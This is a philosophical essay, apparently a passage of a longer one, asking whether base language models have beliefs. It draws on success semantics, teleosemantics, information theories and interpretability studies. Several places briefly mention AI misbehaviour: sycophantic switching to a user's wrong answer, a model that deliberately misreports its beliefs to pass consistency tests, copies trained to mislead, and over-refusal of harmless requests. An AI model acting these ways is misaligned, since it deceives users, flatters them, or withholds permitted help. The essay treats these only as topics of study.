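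Schwitzgebel replies to Hilary Putnam's example of people who feel pain but suppress every sign of it. He compares these people to sugar on a planet whose inhabitants use technology to stop anything dissolving in their water. The sugar is still soluble, because only the interference stops it dissolving. This comparison doesn't help with the Watchers, since nothing is interfering with their behaviour.

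A functionalist, who thinks that a state's causal role makes it a belief, might reply that the Watcher's state lacks an essential part of that role, which is guiding action. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella, and someone who only imagines rain doesn't. Without that difference, the functionalist might ask, what makes the Watcher's state an expectation and not a daydream? Expectations respond to evidence in a way that daydreams don't. The clouds produced the Watcher's expectation, and sunshine would end it. Functionalists can include perception and inference in the causal role of belief to accommodate this, but then they have less reason to insist that belief requires desire.

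The judgement that the Watcher has beliefs carries over less clearly to a base model. We imagine the Watcher as conscious and looking at the sky. Without conscious experience, it resembles a weather station that keeps records and extrapolates from them, and few people would say that a weather station believes anything. A base model also can't see the sky. It responds directly only to text, so the comparison better supports the claim that it has beliefs about text than the claim that it has beliefs about rain.

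### Useful to whom?

Ramsey's original suggestion avoids the problem of the empty set, because an action can be useful to a creature that wants nothing. For example, avoiding poison is useful to a chicken whether or not it has desires.

It is much harder to say what is good for a base model, since nothing it writes can feed it or poison it. One candidate is survival, because developers tend to keep and copy models that predict well. But they judge a model by its overall performance, so writing "Vienna" on one occasion will hardly ever affect whether it survives. If it did, writing "Vienna" would help the model when the developers liked the result, and the state that led the model to write it would be a belief about what they like.

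The output might instead be useful to the people who read it. If a traveller wants to reach Vienna by river, the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna" is useful to her exactly when the Danube flows through Vienna. This gives the model's state the content we would expect, but it does the same for a sentence in a guidebook, and guidebooks don't believe anything. Readers also have different purposes, and someone who collects common mistakes about geography would find a false sentence more useful. On Ramsey's account, then, a base model either has no beliefs, because nothing is useful to it, or has beliefs about the world in a sense that also applies to guidebooks.

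### States that guide action directly

Nanay applies success semantics only to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately guide a movement. To grasp an apple, for example, you have to represent its position and size. Such a state is correct under the condition that makes the action more likely to succeed, whatever else is in your mind. A correct representation also makes reaching, which is part of grasping, more likely to succeed, so Nanay uses the largest action for which this is true. Lifting doesn't qualify, because you might grasp the apple and still have the wrong idea about how to lift it.

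This definition doesn't mention desire. A grasp succeeds when your hand closes on the apple, whatever you wanted the apple for. Nanay adds in a footnote that we may need to assume the action takes place, so that paralysis doesn't prevent a state from having content.

The closest equivalent in a base model is the activity in its last layer that gives "Vienna" a high probability. If the action is only to produce this probability, it can't fail, so no condition makes success more likely. If the action is to predict the next token, it succeeds when "Vienna" comes next in the text, and the activity represents that it will. But then something has to make the output a prediction. We can tell what counts as success in grasping from the kind of action it is, whereas a list of probabilities could be a forecast, a recommendation or instructions to a sampling program.

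The content would also be very thin. In Nanay's example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as the actor Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents the position of his face, not who he is. Similarly, a state that only guides the output of "Vienna" need not represent whether the word means the Austrian capital or the town in Virginia.

Nanay uses an example to argue that pragmatic representations aren't beliefs. If you put on goggles that shift everything to the left and throw a basketball at a basket, you will miss at first and then improve. When you take the goggles off, you have to learn again. Nanay argues that your beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while you relearn the throw, so the state that guides the throw must be something else. Even if a base model has pragmatic representations, they don't give it beliefs.

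Ruth Millikan's 1995 paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* discusses another kind of simple state, which both describes how things are and directs what to do. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys, an example Papineau uses in *Teleosemantics* (2016), seem to be like this. The eagle call makes other monkeys look up. It means both "there is an eagle" and "look up", so the listeners don't have to work out what to do from a separate belief and desire.

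A base model's probabilities seem to work as both descriptions and instructions. Suppose the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40 after "The Danube flows through". This number can serve as a description of how often people continue such a text with "Vienna", and as an instruction to the sampling program to choose "Vienna" 40 per cent of the time.

But the two roles are separate here, as they are not for the monkeys. In ordinary pretraining, the model does no sampling for the number to direct. When the model generates text, the number does direct the sampling, but as we saw, it is then automatically accurate as a forecast of the model's own next token. It can be wrong only if it describes how people would continue the text. For example, 0.40 is wrong if they would write "Vienna" only 30 per cent of the time.

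On this account, a base model could represent how people tend to continue texts. But Millikan regards states that both describe the world and direct action as more primitive than beliefs. A belief only describes, so the same belief can serve different goals at different times. A creature can use a belief only if it also represents goals, and the model we are considering has none.

### Function in place of desire

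Teleosemantics is structured like success semantics but uses function where success semantics uses desire. In Papineau's general formula, a *consumer* (whatever uses a representation *R*) has the purpose of achieving an end *E* and responds to *R* with behaviour *B*. *R* represents the condition *C* under which *B* brings about *E*. A desire for water is one kind of consumer, and its end is to get water into the body. But since ends come from selection, a system without desires can still have them, and *C* is then not trivial.

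The theory allows for frequent error. Papineau imagines that vervet monkeys give most of their eagle calls in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The calls would still mean "eagle", because looking up has helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle.

A network's tendency to continue "The Danube flows through" with "Vienna" helped it in training whenever "Vienna" came next, including in novels and in texts by people who knew nothing about rivers. The network's state therefore represents something about text, by the standard that gives the monkeys' calls their meaning.

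*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the internal states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards what people believe. It also argues that a system can understand things without representing the world, so pretrained models may still understand something.

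*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that a purely pretrained model has the function of predicting the most probable next token. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) also finds it implausible that language models are a source of mental content.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, doubts that teleosemantics is much use for language models. The theory became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu argues that it is no longer convincing when applied to systems selected for adequate language. On this account, language models borrow their connection to the world from human raters. A base model hasn't had any raters, so it has an even weaker claim to such a connection.

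Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic, arguing that training may select for representations of the world. Papineau's account of vision shows how such selection might work. Some parts of the visual system detect edges, and other parts use their signals to represent whole objects. The detectors represent edges because the other parts use those signals in ways that suit edges. A state in a network could likewise represent the course of a river if later layers used it to predict which cities a ship would pass and which languages its passengers would hear.

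But as in the "Paris" example, those later layers would have matched the text equally well if the state had represented what people write. Papineau's way of telling functions apart also favours the interpretation that the state represents text. On his view, the heart's specific function is to pump blood because that is its most immediate effect, even though pumping also keeps the animal alive. The most immediate effect for which training selected the network as a whole is predicting text accurately.

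A base model would then represent, for example, that "Vienna" often follows certain words. Such a state can be false, so the model has more than the empty contents we derived from Whyte's principle. But most people who ask whether a model believes that the Danube flows through Vienna don't mean a state of this kind. The content also depends on the network's history, so another network that ended up with exactly the same weights by chance would write the same sentences but represent nothing.

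These states may not be beliefs either. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau holds that beliefs have no results of their own, and that their normal purpose is to help satisfy whichever desires they combine with. He contrasts people with insects, which have many fixed routines but little ability to modify them in response to information. On this view, a system without desires can have states with content but not beliefs.

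### Information without a purpose

Informational theories try to explain content without purposes. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). In the same way, some of a base model's activity carries information that the current text is about the Danube.

The activity might also carry information about the river itself, because people saw the river and wrote about it. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe text as an indirect informational link to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) make the related suggestion that the history of the texts a model receives may be enough for its words to refer to things, even if the model cannot grasp that history.

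However, information depends on variation. Smoke carries information about fire because there are times when there is no fire. Vienna has been on the Danube for as long as people have been writing the training texts, so no state of the network could vary with whether it is there. An informational theory is much better at explaining how a model could represent something that changes from text to text, such as the topic of a passage or the position in a game of Othello. It doesn't easily explain beliefs about permanent facts.

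Information alone also can't explain how a state could be wrong. Suppose a state is usually active when the text is about the Danube but sometimes when it is about the Rhine. Strictly, it carries the information that the text is about one river or the other, so it isn't wrong when the text is about the Rhine. Papineau similarly argues that if a belief represented everything that could cause it, the belief that you have an ice cream in front of you would be true even when the ice cream was plastic.

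Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore combine information with a history of selection or learning. On their view, a state represents something because the system came to use that state for the information it carries. But this brings back the question of what the system uses the information for, and the obvious answer for a base model is predicting text. They think the case for content about the world is strongest for models fine-tuned with human ratings.

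They don't think giving a model senses would be enough. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. This network would receive views of the sky as well as words about it, but it would still be learning to continue a record, much as a base model does. If they are right, seeing the sky doesn't by itself explain why a Watcher's expectation is about rain.

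### How much the argument proves

Success semantics rules out beliefs in a model without desires only if the theory is meant to account for every belief. Nanay adopts Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between *immodest* theories, which aim to explain all mental content, and *modest* ones, which explain only the most basic kinds. Whyte's theory is immodest, so if it is right, premise 2 is true and a base model without desires has no beliefs. If success semantics is modest, it leaves most of the model's states unexplained, but that is not evidence that they lack content.

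The case of the Watcher without desires is a good reason to prefer a modest theory. If this Watcher believes that it will rain, then a mind can have beliefs without desires, and premise 2 is false. But this doesn't show that a base model has beliefs, because the model might lack whatever gives the Watcher's states their content.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a more practical approach in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They ask whether an internal state is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. None of these conditions involves desire, so researchers can test a base model for them. Meeting them would be evidence that a state works like a belief, but it wouldn't show whether the belief is about the world or about text.

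We also can't tell from a model's sentences whether it has beliefs. Grindrod argues that a language model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content, because they belong to a language that already exists. If so, a base model could write a true sentence about the Danube without having any beliefs about the river.

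## The same network before and after post-training

A post-trained assistant is a better candidate for having desires than the base model it came from. If a network without desires can't have beliefs, as in the strict argument, then a network could believe nothing before post-training and a great deal afterwards, even if the state that leads it to write "Vienna" hasn't changed. This seems odd, and a looser reading of success semantics avoids it.

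### Beliefs waiting for a desire

On the conditional reading, a network's state is a belief if it would combine with desires, supposing the network had some, to produce behaviour that succeeds when the belief is true. The state's truth condition depends on desires the network could acquire as well as any it already has. There are many such desires, so the truth condition is no longer trivial.

Suppose a base model has a state that connects the Danube with Vienna, and someone asks whether the river flows through the city. The state leads the network to answer "yes" if developers have trained it to tell the truth, and "no" if they have trained it to mislead people. Both answers succeed exactly when the Danube flows through Vienna, just as going left for water and going right for dry ground succeeded in the same situations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* similarly argues that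 true beliefs would help a model whether it was interested in telling the truth or in deceiving people.

The Weather Watchers revealed a weakness in conditionals of this kind, because what a Watcher would do depended on how we attached its legs. A trainer could likewise teach the network to say "no" about the Danube and tell the truth about every other river. Its answer about the Danube would then reflect only that training. We should therefore consider only training that neither changes the state nor specifically teaches the network what to do with it. The trainer might, for example, reward true answers about a hundred other rivers and never mention the Danube. We could also use those rewards as evidence about the network's new goal without assuming what it believes about the Danube.

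On the conditional reading, if the base model already had the belief, the post-trained network should answer correctly about the Danube without relearning where it flows. If it has to relearn this, the base model's earlier state wasn't a belief about the river's course.

On this reading, we also can't assume that a base model was trying to be right when it gave a wrong answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a good textbook may give a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong. A base model that writes a wrong answer after "Answer:" may be continuing such a textbook.

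A pretrained network's correct answers can also mislead us about whether it uses logic. One known mechanism completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by dropping the repeated name and writing the remaining one, "Mary". The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", reaching a valid conclusion without using logic. If a network draws its conclusions this way, developers who later want it to spot bad arguments will have to teach it logic from the beginning.

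### What post-training leaves in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal activity of base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the network's activity at one layer and token from the true statement to the false one and measured how far this shifted its output towards "TRUE". They repeated this at every layer and token to map where the relevant information was.

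The maps for the base and fully post-trained versions of Llama were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues also copied activity between the two versions. Copying from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently added some new representations and left the old ones usable.

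They then subtracted the network's average activity on false statements from its average activity on true ones to get a "truthfulness direction", which they could use to classify new statements. The base model's direction classified statements in the post-trained Llama with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy, within four percentage points of the post-trained model's own direction. Pushing the post-trained model's activity along the base model's direction also changed its verdicts about as much as pushing it along its own direction.

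The direction associated with refusing requests changed far more. The post-trained Llama refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if post-training changed what the network does with its information without changing the information. But refusing is a behaviour, and we can't equate the direction that controls it with a desire. Adding the base model's refusal direction to a version fine-tuned only on example answers did, however, make that version refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests.

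In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong answer. In one example, the model switches its answer from helium to hydrogen. They traced the switch to *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. Some early heads carry the user's opinion, and later ones retrieve the answer the model will give.

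They repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, inserting the wrong answer as a plain statement because "I" and "you" have no settled meaning in a base model's text. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its output with its output from another run and calculated how far this restored the original answer, where 1 is full restoration. Nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads were the same in both versions, and their average effect was about 0.12 in each. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same. But the ten strongest opinion heads after instruction tuning had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

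The answer-retrieval heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give, so when the user prefers hydrogen, they retrieve hydrogen. Their stability shows that post-training kept a mechanism for using information, but not that it kept a particular belief. The base model's opinion heads don't require a wish to agree with anyone, because an assertion that the answer is hydrogen is a good reason to expect the text to repeat it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the belief about helium survived while the wish to agree with the user grew.

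### When a state is belief-like

We can apply the four standards from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to Llama's truthfulness direction. Each is a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things we would expect the model to know. Coherence requires it to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

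The remaining standard, use, is closest to success semantics. Suppose a model that has to save money chooses a $50 record player over a $75 one. If researchers shift its internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", and it then chooses the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", it was probably using that state as a belief.

Llama's truthfulness direction does fairly well. Du and colleagues derived it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The sets covered subjects from chemical elements to Spanish vocabulary, so the results are evidence of accuracy and some uniformity. Their steering experiments are evidence of use. Coherence needs more demanding tests. Some earlier probes classified ordinary facts with over 80 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital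 of France".

Even a state that did well on all four standards might not represent truth. It might instead represent what is both true and easy to check online, or what most people in the West believe. Researchers can't tell which, because they have to test the state on settled facts, where all three coincide.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more broadly to relying on internal evidence. They distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and base everything she says in court on this, while privately doubting it. Acceptance can be coherent, extend across subjects and guide action, so it could meet the same standards. To find out what the lawyer believes, we would have to see what she does outside court,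 or when the stakes or the evidence change.

Using an example from neuroscience, they compare searching for beliefs inside a network to studying an ostrich feather on its own, which would never lead anyone to discover flight. They think researchers should first observe what models do in many different contexts, and use this to decide what to look for inside. Their objection applies to the experiments on Llama's truthfulness direction, where the model's only task was to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE" after seeing four labelled examples.

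### Whether choices fit beliefs

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides behavioural evidence of the kind that Friedman and Duede want. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, ratings and decisions.

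Many of the decisions came with different goals. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 25 per cent chance of kidney disease. It should recommend a test if the prompt sets the threshold for testing at 20 per cent, but not if the threshold is 33 per cent. It should also accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, since its expected gain is 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. It should refuse the bet if it would gain only two points, because its expected loss would be 0.25 points.

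Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other outputs. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For the best models, they remained accurate when the prompt presented the goal in a way not used in the fitting. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

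This is close to what the conditional reading requires, because one inferred belief explains what a model does for many different goals. But the number comes from the outputs, and nobody located a corresponding state in the network. The models were also post-trained assistants, so the results don't show whether the beliefs existed before post-training, and some probably didn't. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, roughly half the variation in the models' probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Part of what a model believes may therefore form as it reasons.

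Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a less perfect fit between models' stated probabilities and their diagnoses. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the patient's condition, adding its diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of who was ill. Adding it reduced the prediction error in all 16 combinations of model setting and medical task, by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

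The models' choices generally moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception. But as Yamin and colleagues point out, even a perfect fit would show only that a model behaved as if it held the stated belief. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass the same tests.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a task where it had to move through a small grid, collect a key and open a door. Probes of the model's internal activity estimated where it believed it was and whether it believed it had the key, and another program inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. Okcu and colleagues then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move, given those estimated beliefs and preferences. This gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately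 and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

The probes identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1 per cent afterwards, so reasoning didn't help by making that information easier to read. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. So a network can contain information that it fails to act on. However, even after reasoning, the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2 per cent of the model's moves, where each move was one of four options. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from a mistake about what the model wanted.

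A better test of the conditional reading would combine these approaches. Researchers could train one copy of a base model to tell the truth and another to mislead, leaving rivers out of both sets of training examples. They could then find the base model's state for "the Danube flows through Vienna" and push it towards falsity in each copy. If the truthful copy's answer changed from "yes" to "no" and the misleading copy's from "no" to "yes", a state from before post-training would serve two opposite goals.

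### The encyclopedia objection

The main objection to the conditional reading is that it seems to imply that encyclopedias have beliefs, much as Ramsey's account threatened to imply that guidebooks do. Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna." A merchant who wants to send goods there by boat uses the river, and a general who wants to stop the goods blocks it. Both plans depend on the sentence being true. If a state counts as a belief just because it would lead to success when combined with desires, the sentence appears to qualify.

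We can't answer this by pointing out that a network uses the same state for many goals. That doesn't distinguish a network from a book, because the merchant and the general use the same entry for different goals. Versatility does help exclude states with a single use, such as the neuron in Othello-GPT that only promotes one move.

Showing that the information came before the desire doesn't help much either, since the entry was in the encyclopedia before the merchant opened it. It still matters whether post-training created the supposed belief, because if it did, the base model had even less of a belief than the encyclopedia. The experiments on Llama suggest that many representations of simple facts existed before post-training. But a reader's desires don't create an encyclopedia's facts, so this only makes the base model comparable to the encyclopedia.

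A more promising difference is who interprets the text. The merchant has to understand the language, find the entry, and work out what it implies for her boats, so the entry leads to action only through her other beliefs. If engineers built a robot that reads the encyclopedia and plans voyages, we might say that the robot has beliefs and uses the book as its memory. We still wouldn't say that the book believed anything while it was on the shelf, because the engineers supplied everything that turned its sentences into actions.

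The evidence suggests that a base model already has much of the interpreter. The base Llama could classify statements after four examples, and pushing its activity along its truthfulness direction changed its verdicts substantially. Most of the heads that retrieve answers were also in place before post-training. For facts like these, post-training seems to direct an existing interpreter more than it builds a new one.

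A base model can also carry a change in one fact over to others. If a story begins by saying that engineers have diverted the Danube away from Vienna, the model may describe empty docks in the city. By contrast, the encyclopedia's entry on Vienna stays the same when someone corrects its entry on the Danube.

These differences seem real, but they concern interpretation and inference and have little to do with desire. The conditional reading can exclude the encyclopedia only by adding that the system itself can combine the state with other states and with a goal. Success then still determines what a belief is about, but it no longer determines on its own which states are beliefs. This addition brings the theory closer to functionalism, which could also count the Watcher without desires as a believer.

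A defender of the strict reading could accept all this and still deny that a base model has beliefs. A state might become a belief only when the network acquires a desire, even if the state itself never changes, just as a key can't open anything until someone makes a lock that fits it. Both sides could then agree about how the network works and what the state would be about, and disagree only about when to start calling it a belief.

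### Goals given in a prompt

Smolin and Wilder changed their models' goals by changing the prompt, without further training. We can do something similar with a base model. Given "To reach Vienna by boat, take the", it might write "Danube". Given a story about a spy who wants to send a boat the wrong way, it might have him tell the captain that the Danube goes nowhere near Vienna. The same information would then lead to opposite statements. By contrast, writing "mislead the reader" on the first page of an encyclopedia doesn't change how any of its entries guide action.

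A prompt like this doesn't show that the network has a desire, so it isn't enough if the theory requires an actual one. The wish to mislead belongs to the spy, if to anyone, and it would fail Whyte's test because the weights are frozen.

The conditional reading requires only evidence of what the state would do in combination with a desire. Prompting has an advantage over post-training as a source of this evidence because it doesn't change the weights, so no one can object that extra training created the belief along with the goal. But the prompt must leave out the fact in question, or the model could copy it.

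Prompted goals could also help us tell beliefs about the world from beliefs about what people write. Researchers could give a base model two openings about a common misconception, one written by an expert correcting it and one by a person who shares it. If one internal state consistently supported the true answer and another consistently supported the popular one, the first would represent more than popular opinion.

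After post-training, the network might still represent what experts write rather than how things are. To test this, researchers could ask about something that no one has written down but that the network could work out, such as whether a certain barge can pass under every bridge between two small towns. A captain who acted on the answer would succeed only if it was true of the bridges. A sceptic could reply that the network had worked out what an expert would write about them. If the expert would be right, the captain's success wouldn't show whether the network's belief was about the bridges or about what an expert would write, just as in the "Paris" example.
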